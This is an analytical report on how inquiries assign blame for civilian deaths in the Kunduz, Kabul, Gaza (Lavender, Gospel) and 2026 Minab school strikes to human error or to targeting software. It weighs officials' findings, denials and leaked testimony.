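| No single system for checking targets against the no-strike list | With an automatic check, headquarters gets an alert a minute before firing | Probably, if someone reads it and calls the aircraft |

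The crew lacked the no-strike list because the aircraft left early, the email failed and nobody passed on the hospital's location by voice. Each was a but-for cause of the crew not knowing the location, since they would have had it if any one of these had gone differently. It is less certain that having it would have prevented the attack, because staff at Bagram had the list and did not use it. The crew might also have left the list unread if they had to search it by hand. They might have done better if their system could plot protected sites on the map they were aiming with.

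Campbell called the communications breakdown a "technical failure" but did not use that term for the sensors' inaccuracy, although there is a stronger case that the inaccuracy was a but-for cause. This may be because the sensors were working normally. Sensors lose accuracy at long range, and the crew had moved away for a good reason. As with Aegis on the Vincennes, the sensors could still have contributed to the error without malfunctioning.

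The tool in the last row would have helped. A computer can easily compare one set of coordinates with a list of protected places, and in this case the list was correct. Tired staff at Bagram did not make this comparison in a minute, but a simple program could have made it in a second. Kunduz is therefore some evidence in favour of decision-support software, at least for narrow checks against accurate data.

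### Human error, discipline and the question of a war crime

Campbell concluded that the deaths were "the direct result of avoidable human error, compounded by process and equipment failures", and that fatigue and the pace of operations had also contributed. The investigators found that neither those who requested the strike nor the crew who carried it out had taken appropriate steps to verify the target. They also found that the ground commander had no authority, in the circumstances, to direct the crew to attack the building.

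The attack probably required both the inaccurate sensors and the crew's decision to ignore the later, correct reading, so the but-for test does not support Campbell's ranking of human error first. A better argument for the ranking is that the coordinates were right again before anyone fired, so people had the last chance to prevent the deaths. That is a good reason to ask what the crew and the headquarters staff should have done, but a poor guide to what the military should repair, because a working data link or an automatic check may be easier to provide than a crew that never fixates.

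Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, but not that they had committed a war crime. CENTCOM explained that the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts", and the investigators had found that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew the building was a hospital. The radio call to Bagram supports that finding, because a crew that meant to attack a hospital would probably not have given its coordinates to a headquarters that held the no-strike list.

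The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) points out that some interpretations of international law conflict with the military's view that an unintentional strike is not a war crime. A lawyer who thinks recklessness is enough would ask about the contradictory coordinates, the absence of hostile activity and the missing checks, all of which are in the military's own findings. RFE/RL (2016) reports that nobody faced a court martial, so no court has ruled on whether these findings amount to recklessness.

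Commanders instead took administrative action against 16 people, including a general. They suspended one officer from command and ordered him out of Afghanistan, sent six people to counselling, issued letters of reprimand to seven and ordered two to retrain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital in Afghanistan* (2016). Boards also reviewed whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. CENTCOM lists equipment failures, which Campbell had ranked below human error, among the mitigating factors that led commanders to choose these measures.

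### Why MSF wanted an outside inquiry

MSF published its own review in November 2015, drawing on interviews with its staff, emails, phone records and satellite images from before and after the attack. The review covers how MSF supplied the coordinates and includes a log of its calls to military authorities. Outsiders can use these records to check at least part of the military's timeline. MSF was also the military's main source for the number of casualties. Hickman's team counted at least 30 dead. MSF later raised the figure to 42, including 14 of its own staff, and CENTCOM repeated that figure without verifying it.

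Christopher Stokes, MSF's general director, said that to the staff inside the hospital, the attack appeared to have "a purpose to kill and destroy". But he added that "we don't have the view from the cockpit", or from inside the American and Afghan chains of command (MSF). After Campbell presented the findings, Stokes accused US forces of gross negligence. He objected that the hospital had apparently become a target because it was the nearest large building to an open field (The Guardian, *Kunduz hospital attack*, 2015).

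MSF (2015) called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body set up under Additional Protocol I. The commission needs the consent of the states concerned, and neither the American nor the Afghan government had given it. The Pentagon rejected calls for an independent inquiry. Officers briefed MSF for two hours the day before they released the report, but MSF could not read it until it was public (MSF (2016)).

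MSF had a good case for an outside investigation. The three generals who investigated came from outside Campbell's command, but Campbell ordered the investigation, approved it and decided most of the discipline. His headquarters had received the hospital's coordinates and passed them to subordinate headquarters, so he was approving findings about a process his staff had taken part in. A joint NATO and Afghan team reached broadly similar conclusions, but it also represented forces involved in the operation. An outside commission could have asked the Afghan units that supplied the description of the building what they knew, which can't be inferred from evidence that the American crew made an honest mistake.

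### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. Operators had watched the car for about eight hours and believed it carried explosives for an attack on the airport. The driver was an aid worker. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike. In November 2021 he attributed it to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of the law of war. The drone's video briefly showed a child about two minutes before the launch. Said thought people watching in real time could easily have missed the child.

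Crootof attributes both strikes to confirmation bias. That fits the Kabul strike well, and it also fits the gunship crew, who kept treating the hospital as the NDS building after their instruments had pointed to a different place. It explains less about the staff at Bagram, whose main failure was not comparing two sets of coordinates.

The Kabul strike also complicates the argument that such errors come mainly from speed. The operators had hours, but that gave them more of the driver's ordinary stops to misread as preparation for an attack. More time helps only if someone uses it to look for evidence that the target is wrong. After the strike, Said recommended better procedures for countering confirmation bias.

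These two strikes show that people can misidentify a target without AI, so an inquiry into a strike that did use AI should not treat the same mistakes as signs of a software error. Neither the two strikes nor the study of Afghan incidents that Crootof cites shows whether such mistakes are more or less frequent with AI. The study gives only the share of strikes that went wrong because of misidentification, among all those that went wrong. A comparison would need the number of misidentifications per strike, with and without the software.

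### What a command file records

The investigation files for these strikes are strongest on what people sent, ordered and filmed. Investigators at Kunduz could establish which coordinates the air controller gave, what the crew told Bagram a minute before firing, and when MSF's warnings arrived. Replaying the drone's video let Said find a child whom the operators had missed.

Such files contain much weaker evidence of what appeared on a screen and who looked at it. Campbell reported that headquarters "did not realize" the coordinates matched a place on the no-strike list. This could mean that staff never opened the list, that they searched it with a mistyped number, or that the match appeared on a screen nobody was watching. A log of searches in the no-strike database between 2:07 and 2:38 would distinguish between the first two possibilities. Without one, investigators have to rely on the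 memories of staff who know they may be disciplined. Said's review has a similar gap, because the video does not show where each operator was looking.

If a strike involved a ranking program, the missing evidence would matter most. Excellent radio transcripts might show who ordered the strike, but not whether the target ranked 14th or 600th on the list, or whether anyone had opened the warning attached to it. Investigators would then describe in detail what people did, with almost no account of the program.

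The redacted Kunduz report that CENTCOM released also leaves out the times of many events and the transcripts of radio traffic and interviews, as Geographical Imaginations' *Killing over Kunduz* (2016) found in a close reading. Outsiders can learn from the public summaries that the crew set aside a correct reading before firing, but not how long the crew had to think about it.

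## Insider testimony and official denial: algorithmic targeting in Gaza

The Kunduz investigators could interview the crew and read the command's files, but no outside investigator is known to have had similar access to the Israeli military's targeting software in Gaza. Most of what the public knows about the software comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. The military denies much of what the officers said.

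### What the officers described

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. The Israeli military said it attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, which draws on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, attributes part of that pace to the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that processes surveillance data and recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that an AI-based target unit produced 100 targets a day in 2021, while in earlier years the military might find 50 in Gaza in a year. A former officer said that a person looks at each target before an attack but does not need to spend long on it.

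Lavender is a program that marks people as potential targets. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that engineers trained the program on data about known militants, and that it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those militants. Officers chose the threshold score above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer, identified as B., said they lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that at its peak the system marked 37,000 people. At low thresholds it also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

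The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's marks by hand and found 90% correct. The army then let officers act on the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check was whether the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt he added only "a stamp of approval".

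"Where's Daddy?", one of several tracking programs, followed the phones of marked people and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. The air force could then bomb the house. One officer recalled adding some 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

The officers also described fixed limits on civilian deaths. One put the limit for a junior militant at 20 civilians in the first weeks, another at 15. B. said it fell to five after a week and later rose again. The army allowed more than 100 for some senior commanders. A program predicted the deaths by taking the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have fled. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people, even if two other families had moved in.

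### The military's reply

The Israeli military (IDF) published its full response to The Guardian, which had reported the same officers' accounts. The IDF denied having any AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system the newspaper described was "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". According to the IDF, the database gave analysts up-to-date information on militants and was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

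According to the statement, directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Commanders must also assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike, based on what they know beforehand. The military said it chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings, that the clear majority are precision-guided, and that it takes various steps to reduce harm to civilians. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said that exceptional incidents are investigated.

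Some of the military's denial is compatible with the testimony. The military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, and a unit can ignore a directive. Lavender's output could formally have been a set of leads if an officer still had to approve each name, even when approval took 20 seconds. Most munitions could have been precision-guided even if, as three officers said, junior militants were targeted with unguided bombs. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the two accounts, points out that the military does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

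On three points they do conflict:

- The officers say a program scored people by how likely they were to be militants. The military says it uses no such system.
- The officers say the army itself approved acting on the lists without an independent check. If so, the fault wasn't a few units cutting corners, and the military's account of its own rules is wrong or incomplete for those weeks.
- The officers say fixed limits replaced case-by-case judgement of civilian harm for junior targets. The military says it does not make such assessments "categorically".

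The first denial is the hardest to accept, because one of the military's own commanders had described such a tool. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, presented a program that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that the army had first used it in Gaza in May 2021 and that people make the final decisions. The military may therefore mean only that its software doesn't make those decisions, which would be true of almost any decision-support system.

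Documents would easily settle the second disagreement. An October 2023 order approving automatic use of the lists would support the officers' account, while a standing order for full checks, together with logs showing that analysts opened the raw intelligence, would support the military's.

### What the 10% figure measures

Chance has little effect on a sample of several hundred. With 300 people and 90% correct, the usual margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. What the staff counted as correct is more doubtful. An officer who had worked with Lavender's data scientists said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff used the same loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker marked by Lavender as a correct identification.

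The 10 per cent error rate also depends on the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known militants, so the error rate should rise. A 10 per cent rate would mean 3,700 wrong marks among the 37,000 people marked at the peak, but the threshold was probably low then, so the true number may have been higher.

People also passed their phones to others as they fled. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes came from targets who had given their phone to a son, a brother or some other man. Checking for a male voice can't detect that, so the 20-second review would have removed few of these errors.

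### Why an error rate doesn't explain a particular death

One of the officers, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the air force bombs 100 such houses with everyone at home, but Lavender wrongly marked ten of the men as militants. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, 900 of them alongside correctly marked militants and 110, including the ten mismarked men, in the other houses. About 89% of the civilian deaths would have happened even if Lavender had made no errors. If an investigator knows only that a child died in one of these strikes, a wrong mark is an unlikely explanation. The decision to bomb militants at home and the number of civilian deaths allowed explain far more of the deaths.

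If the man killed was the intended target and was not a militant, it is more likely that Lavender marked him wrongly, but the error could also have come from an old list compiled by hand, a phone number assigned to the wrong person, or an informer. Calculating the probability of necessity would require the error rate of staff working without Lavender, which nobody has published. That rate may also be the wrong comparison. B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so many of the marked men would probably not have been on any list without Lavender. For those men, the mark looks like a but-for cause of the strike, whether or not it was correct.

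To connect one strike to one output, an investigator would need the man's score, the threshold that day, the alert that placed him at home, the approval, the strike order and the identities of the dead, all tied to the same target. The military may well have the records up to the strike order. But the officers said it stopped checking the results of strikes on junior targets to save time, and didn't know how many civilians had died or even whether the target had. If so, it never recorded who was killed in those strikes.

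Time stamps would also help investigators distinguish a false location from an outdated one. One officer described a man who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families were in the building. The alert was correct when it arrived, but nobody checked again in the next seven hours, so an inquiry would be wrong to blame the tracking program for a false location.

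The United States has had the same difficulty with a single strike. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) concerns Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student killed by an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A US official had said that machine learning helped find that night's targets, which numbered more than 85. Two years later, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the strike that killed al-Rawi, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether that strike was among those the official had described.

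### The strike on Ibrahim Biari

One specific strike in Gaza has a reported link to an AI tool. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed a block in the Jabalia refugee camp to kill Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that Israeli intelligence had been unable to find him, and that officers then got an approximate location by using an AI-assisted audio tool on his phone calls.

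+972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, based on accounts from 15 officers in military intelligence and the Shin Bet security service, reports that when the military had only an approximate underground location for a commander, like that one, it covered the area with bunker-busting bombs. An officer involved in the strikes said that the army allowed around 300 civilian deaths in the attack on Biari and that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, personally approved it. The attack destroyed at least 12 residential buildings and killed at least 126 people, 68 of them children. The military calls the claim that it approved any attack expected to kill hundreds of civilians "baseless."

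If both reports are right, the tool probably passes the but-for test, because officers who couldn't find Biari would have had nowhere to bomb that day. But it made no identification error, since Biari was the man they wanted and he was there. It also didn't determine how many civilians could be killed or whether to flatten a block. A more precise tool might have led to fewer deaths. Without the tool, the officers might have found Biari another way a week later and bombed a different block. Investigators therefore need separate evidence to show that AI contributed to the deaths and that it made a mistake.

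The same investigation shows that insiders' numbers can be uncertain. Two officers said the army allowed up to 300 civilian deaths in a strike on another commander, Ayman Nofal, two weeks earlier, while a third put the number at 100.

### How much support the officers have

| What the officers said | How many said it | Outside support | Military's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of six | None known | Denies that a kill list exists |
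| Staff checked only that the target was male | Several; B. gave the 20 seconds | None known | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| A sample showed 90% accuracy | Several | None known | Not addressed in its reply to The Guardian |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant | Two, with different numbers | Soldiers' testimony and The New York Times | Assesses each target individually |
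| A program signalled when targets were home | Several | Human Rights Watch confirmed such a tool | Not addressed in its reply to The Guardian |
| Strikes hit homes when the target was absent | Three saw a case | Amnesty found a similar case | Reviews targets before strikes |

Outside support for the limits on civilian deaths comes from NZ Herald, which reports that Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member. The New York Times separately reported a limit of 20. Amnesty International describes a strike on an apartment building in Gaza City on 10 October 2023 that killed 40 people. A Hamas member lived upstairs but was out. Nobody has published evidence that any of the three tools helped to select the building.

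Newspapers around the world repeated the Lavender story, but their coverage provides less independent confirmation than it seems to. The Guardian's version rests on the same officers, as The Conversation notes. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the officers were unnamed and said it could not verify their account. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

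Human Rights Watch (2024) did the most useful independent work, examining the 2023 lecture and concluding that the program was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The method, positive-unlabelled learning, trains a model on a set of known militants and a large group of people whose status nobody has confirmed. Because the training data contains no verified civilians, engineers can't calculate the rate of false accusations directly from it. This is consistent with the officers' account that staff had to check a sample by hand.

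Human Rights Watch also found data that the military had apparently posted by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. For each of 620 blocks of Gaza, the data included civilian movements, a running count of attacks and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm exactly what the military used the data for, but thought they included material for projecting civilian harm. The data give decent support to the officers' description of a crude estimate based on pre-war residents. They provide no evidence about Lavender's scores, and Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used any of the tools.

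In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on leaked data from an Israeli intelligence database. As of that May, it listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The comparison suggests that most of the dead were civilians, but it can't show which of them died after a software recommendation.

Microsoft, which sold cloud services to the Israeli defence ministry, said in May 2025 that its own review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. In September, after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, the company found support for parts of the story and cut off some services to the unit. A supplier can check a customer's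 accounts, storage and purchased services, but it usually can't tell whether a stored call ended up in a target file. The first review was therefore not strong evidence that the tools played no part.

### How far anonymous testimony can go

The officers are most reliable about what they did themselves. B. had no obvious reason to invent a 20-second review that makes him look careless. He also said he trusted the software more than he trusted a grieving soldier, and another officer defended accepting its errors for junior targets. People who only wanted to discredit the program probably would not have defended it in these ways.

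The six sources are less reliable on the policy of the whole army, because they can't know how every target room worked and they disagree about timing. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. But the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another officer said tens of thousands of marked people went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right, much of the bombing of junior militants happened before that approval, and Lavender's part in the deaths was smaller than the article suggests.

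The officers quoted in the two investigations also differ on the reliability of collateral damage estimates. One in the first investigation said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." One in the second said the estimates had no connection to reality. Both could be describing the same files, whose exact numbers were often wrong. The difference matters to an inquiry because the first account describes deaths that commanders knowingly accepted, while the second includes deaths they failed to foresee.

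Abraham writes that thousands of Palestinians died "because of the AI program's decisions", but the testimony doesn't establish this. The officers saw Lavender mark people and the army bomb them, but they could not see what the army would have done without the program. Their accounts are strong evidence that Lavender influenced which people the army attacked, but weak evidence of how many fewer it would have killed otherwise. They also complicate any diagnosis of automation bias, because the staff were obeying commanders if those commanders told them to treat a mark more or less as an order.

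### Whether the bombing would have been as heavy without the tools

As a rough comparison, Israel struck between 5,266 and 6,231 targets in 51 days in 2014, or about 100 to 120 a day, and averaged almost 430 a day in the first 35 days of this war. Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force, striking 100 to 200 targets a day, had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. Automated target production is a plausible reason why the air force didn't run out this time.

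But the army had also changed its rules to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target at home, which it had previously done only for senior commanders. Half of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings, which it could choose without a Lavender score. Sources said it attacked them to put pressure on civilians.

A more recent account suggests that political pressure mattered even more. *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu of a +972 and Local Call investigation, describes a cabinet exchange 48 hours into the bombing. Halevi said the military had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. Halevi replied that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu said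 he didn't care about targets and told him to bomb with everything he had.

If that is accurate, the government might have ordered heavy bombing even without the software, and the software would have affected who was killed more than how many. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. An inquiry could test this by asking whether officers and military lawyers would have signed off on the same strikes without a target file for each. Evidence that they refused strikes in the days before the target lists arrived would support his argument.

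### World Central Kitchen and the fact-finding mechanism

On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen, one after another, and killed seven aid workers. By 3 April, according to The Washington Times (2024), Israel was calling the strike a "tragic mistake". Two days later, the military published the findings of an inquiry, which concluded that officers had wrongly believed Hamas gunmen were in the cars and had broken the rules for opening fire. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders.

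The Israeli military can explain a misidentification within a week when it wants to. In this case it had drone video, a small group of officers to question and a convoy whose route the charity had cleared with the army in advance. It was also under intense pressure from the victims' governments. None of these conditions applied when a family was killed at night beside a man with a high score. The published findings cover people's errors but not what software, if any, had shown the officers. They are good evidence of a human mistake, but they provide no evidence on whether the tools contributed.

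The General Staff's fact-finding mechanism conducted the inquiry. Its officers come from outside the chain of command involved and pass their findings to the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal case. By August 2026 the mechanism had reviewed about 150 "exceptional operational incidents" since the war began, according to i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026). That is about one for every hundred targets the military attacked in the first 35 days alone. Owen (2026), in *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, counts two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since 7 October 2023 and calls the inquiries into well-known incidents a smokescreen.

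The word "exceptional" may matter more than the low number. If a program marked a man, an officer confirmed that he was male, and the predicted deaths stayed below the limit, the strike followed the procedure the officers describe and would not have looked exceptional, even if the man was a civil defence worker. A mechanism that starts from departures from the rules is therefore unlikely to find errors that the rules allowed.

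As of early December 2026, no court, UN body or Israeli authority appears to have published a finding on whether one of these tools contributed to a particular death. Airwars wrote in March that Israel had never officially acknowledged killing civilians in an AI-assisted strike. UN special rapporteurs condemned the use of the Gospel and Lavender in April 2024, as OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024) records, but they are independent experts and had no access to the systems. A legal analysis discussed in Kurz's interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026) concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law, but that conclusion concerns the system as a whole and depends on the published descriptions being right.

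In October 2026 a UN commission of inquiry reported that Israel had continued to commit genocide in Gaza after the previous year's ceasefire. Israel dismissed the finding as part of a "misinformation campaign" (Reuters' *UN inquiry says Israel kept committing genocide in Gaza after truce* (2026)). The commission, which was examining violations against Palestinian children, could reach a conclusion about Israel's responsibility as a state without establishing which program, if any, had put a particular house on a target list.

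## Leaks, satellite images and weapon remains: the Minab school, 2026

Outsiders know a lot about the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, but very little about the targeting software. In Gaza, by contrast, published accounts describe the software but rarely connect it to a particular strike. At least two missiles destroyed the Minab school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it. The US military has investigated the strike but has not published its report, so nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

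### What outsiders could establish

Satellite images show that the building was a school. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times report from 11 March by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues, describes how the site changed. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and someone painted the walls blue and pink. The school had also been visible online for years, and Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

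The evidence about the weapon is a little less direct. Amnesty International UK took the flattened roof as a sign of a strike from above. It judged from videos of strikes on the base next door and photographs of missile remains that the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, which only American forces use in this war. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base, but the video doesn't show the school. The photographs of the remains came from Iranian state media. Foreign investigators could not visit the site, and Iran had shut down the internet.

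American statements fill most of that gap. US forces were attacking the base, and in a reconstruction published in July, AP counted at least five damaged buildings in the compound. In May Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). In the summer President Trump was still saying he didn't think "it was us", but he also said he hadn't read the Pentagon's report.

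The published death tolls differ, mostly because they date from different months:

| Who counted | Dead | Children | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | Most of the dead | Official statements |
| Iranian state media, March | 168 | No breakdown | Official statements |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils | Identification of 155 of the dead |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 | Interviews, images and documents |
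| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 | Names found in open sources |

Airwars (2026), the London group that tracks civilian deaths, identified all 157 victims by name, and every child on its list was 13 or younger. Its count and the prosecutor's are the most reliable, and they differ by one death. The prosecutor lowered Iran's official toll, so he is less likely to have deliberately inflated his figure.

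Accounts differ on the interval between the missiles. A teacher who was in the schoolyard told Iranian media that the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes three missiles between 10:00 and 10:45, with the school phoning parents after the first. A Red Crescent doctor also remembered calls after the first missile. But AP and Airwars both found that staff had begun calling parents before any missile arrived, because the war had started. If the teacher is right, nobody could have looked at the first hit before the second, and any human check had to happen before launch.

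### March: old data, and new technology an "unlikely" cause

By 5 March, Reuters had reported that investigators in an initial American inquiry thought US forces were probably responsible. Six days later The New York Times reported that the school was hit because CENTCOM officers had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data whose "target coding" still labelled it as a military building. Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had checked, or whether the DIA had newer information.

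Investigators had also considered whether AI models or "data crunching programs" were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it was probably a common human error. The question was reasonable because five people had said that both the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) warned the next day against basing attacks solely on AI recommendations, though there is no published account of anyone doing so at Minab.

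A week later, the news site Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance, and had probably come from a list the US had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Nobody could say whether they had asked for one at Minab. Albergotti concluded that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

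Both reports give good evidence about where the false label came from, but much weaker evidence about what happened to it afterwards. The officials quoted by The New York Times stressed that their findings were preliminary. The formal investigation had only just begun and was to take months, with interviews of everyone involved, from planners to the people who launched the missiles (Michigan Public (2026)). Albergotti's sources mostly described what reviewers usually do, which can't show what they did with this target. He was right that the early speculation blaming AI had no evidence behind it, but it was too early to write that it "turned out to be wrong".

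Barnes and colleagues compare the strike with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had given the military wrong data based partly on old maps, and planners assumed the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was stretched. Almost the same chain of errors could therefore happen without AI.

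### June and July: a note from 2019 and ignored warnings

In June, Bloomberg reported that an analyst had recognised the school years before the strike. The analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times version. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A US official gave AP a similar account, saying that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school, but the two accounts may share a source.

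The target database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. When asked about these faults, a DIA spokesperson mentioned only the thorough work of the assigned analysts.

The 2019 note shows that the "outdated data" included the building's label as well as the imagery. The Decoder reports that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for at least three years. An analyst who looked closely at that imagery could have seen that the building no longer belonged to the base, and the note shows that one analyst did notice this. The label was older than the imagery, and newer imagery would have helped only if someone had examined it and then corrected the label.

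Target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that checks the intelligence behind a target, was another chance to correct the entry. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

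In July, CNN's sources described a more deliberate failure, recounted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored such warnings for "expediency". Three sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

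If the sources are right, software gave a useful warning, and a second warning of the same kind would probably have achieved little. A better remedy would be a rule that blocks an old target until someone has checked it. But the sources are anonymous, and it is unclear from The New Arab's account whether an alert appeared on the entry for this building or only on many entries like it.

### September: overreliance on Maven

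In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's review. The officials said flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff had expected the system to flag stale data. It also reported that there was no civilian-harm review.

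This only partly contradicts the officials who spoke in March. They were mainly explaining how the school came to have a military label, which Bloomberg's September sources also blamed on old intelligence. The newer claim is about what people expected the software to do with that label, and it comes from officials who had much longer to interview staff. But the public has only a second-hand account, without the interviews or the system's records, so outsiders can't tell whether "overreliance" describes one careless analyst or the way a whole headquarters worked.

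Headlines were far less careful. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, gives Bloomberg's full list of causes, but its title mentions only one. Someone coding incidents for a database from headlines could file Minab under human error using Semafor's and under AI failure using Erfan's, although both articles report that the intelligence was out of date.

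Claude's role is even less clear. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives about the same number for the targets American and Israeli forces hit in the first 24 hours. The figure may therefore describe all the targets that passed through Maven rather than ones Claude found.

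No published account describes anything Claude wrote about the Minab site. If Claude did summarise the file, it would probably have repeated the military label, because the analyst's note was in a tool outside the target database.

### The UN finding

In report A/HRC/63/61, published in September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack", one that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The finding covers both Minab and a strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, which killed 22 people. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives a combined toll of at least 178, which fits the Minab prosecutor's count of 156 plus the 22 killed in Lamerd.

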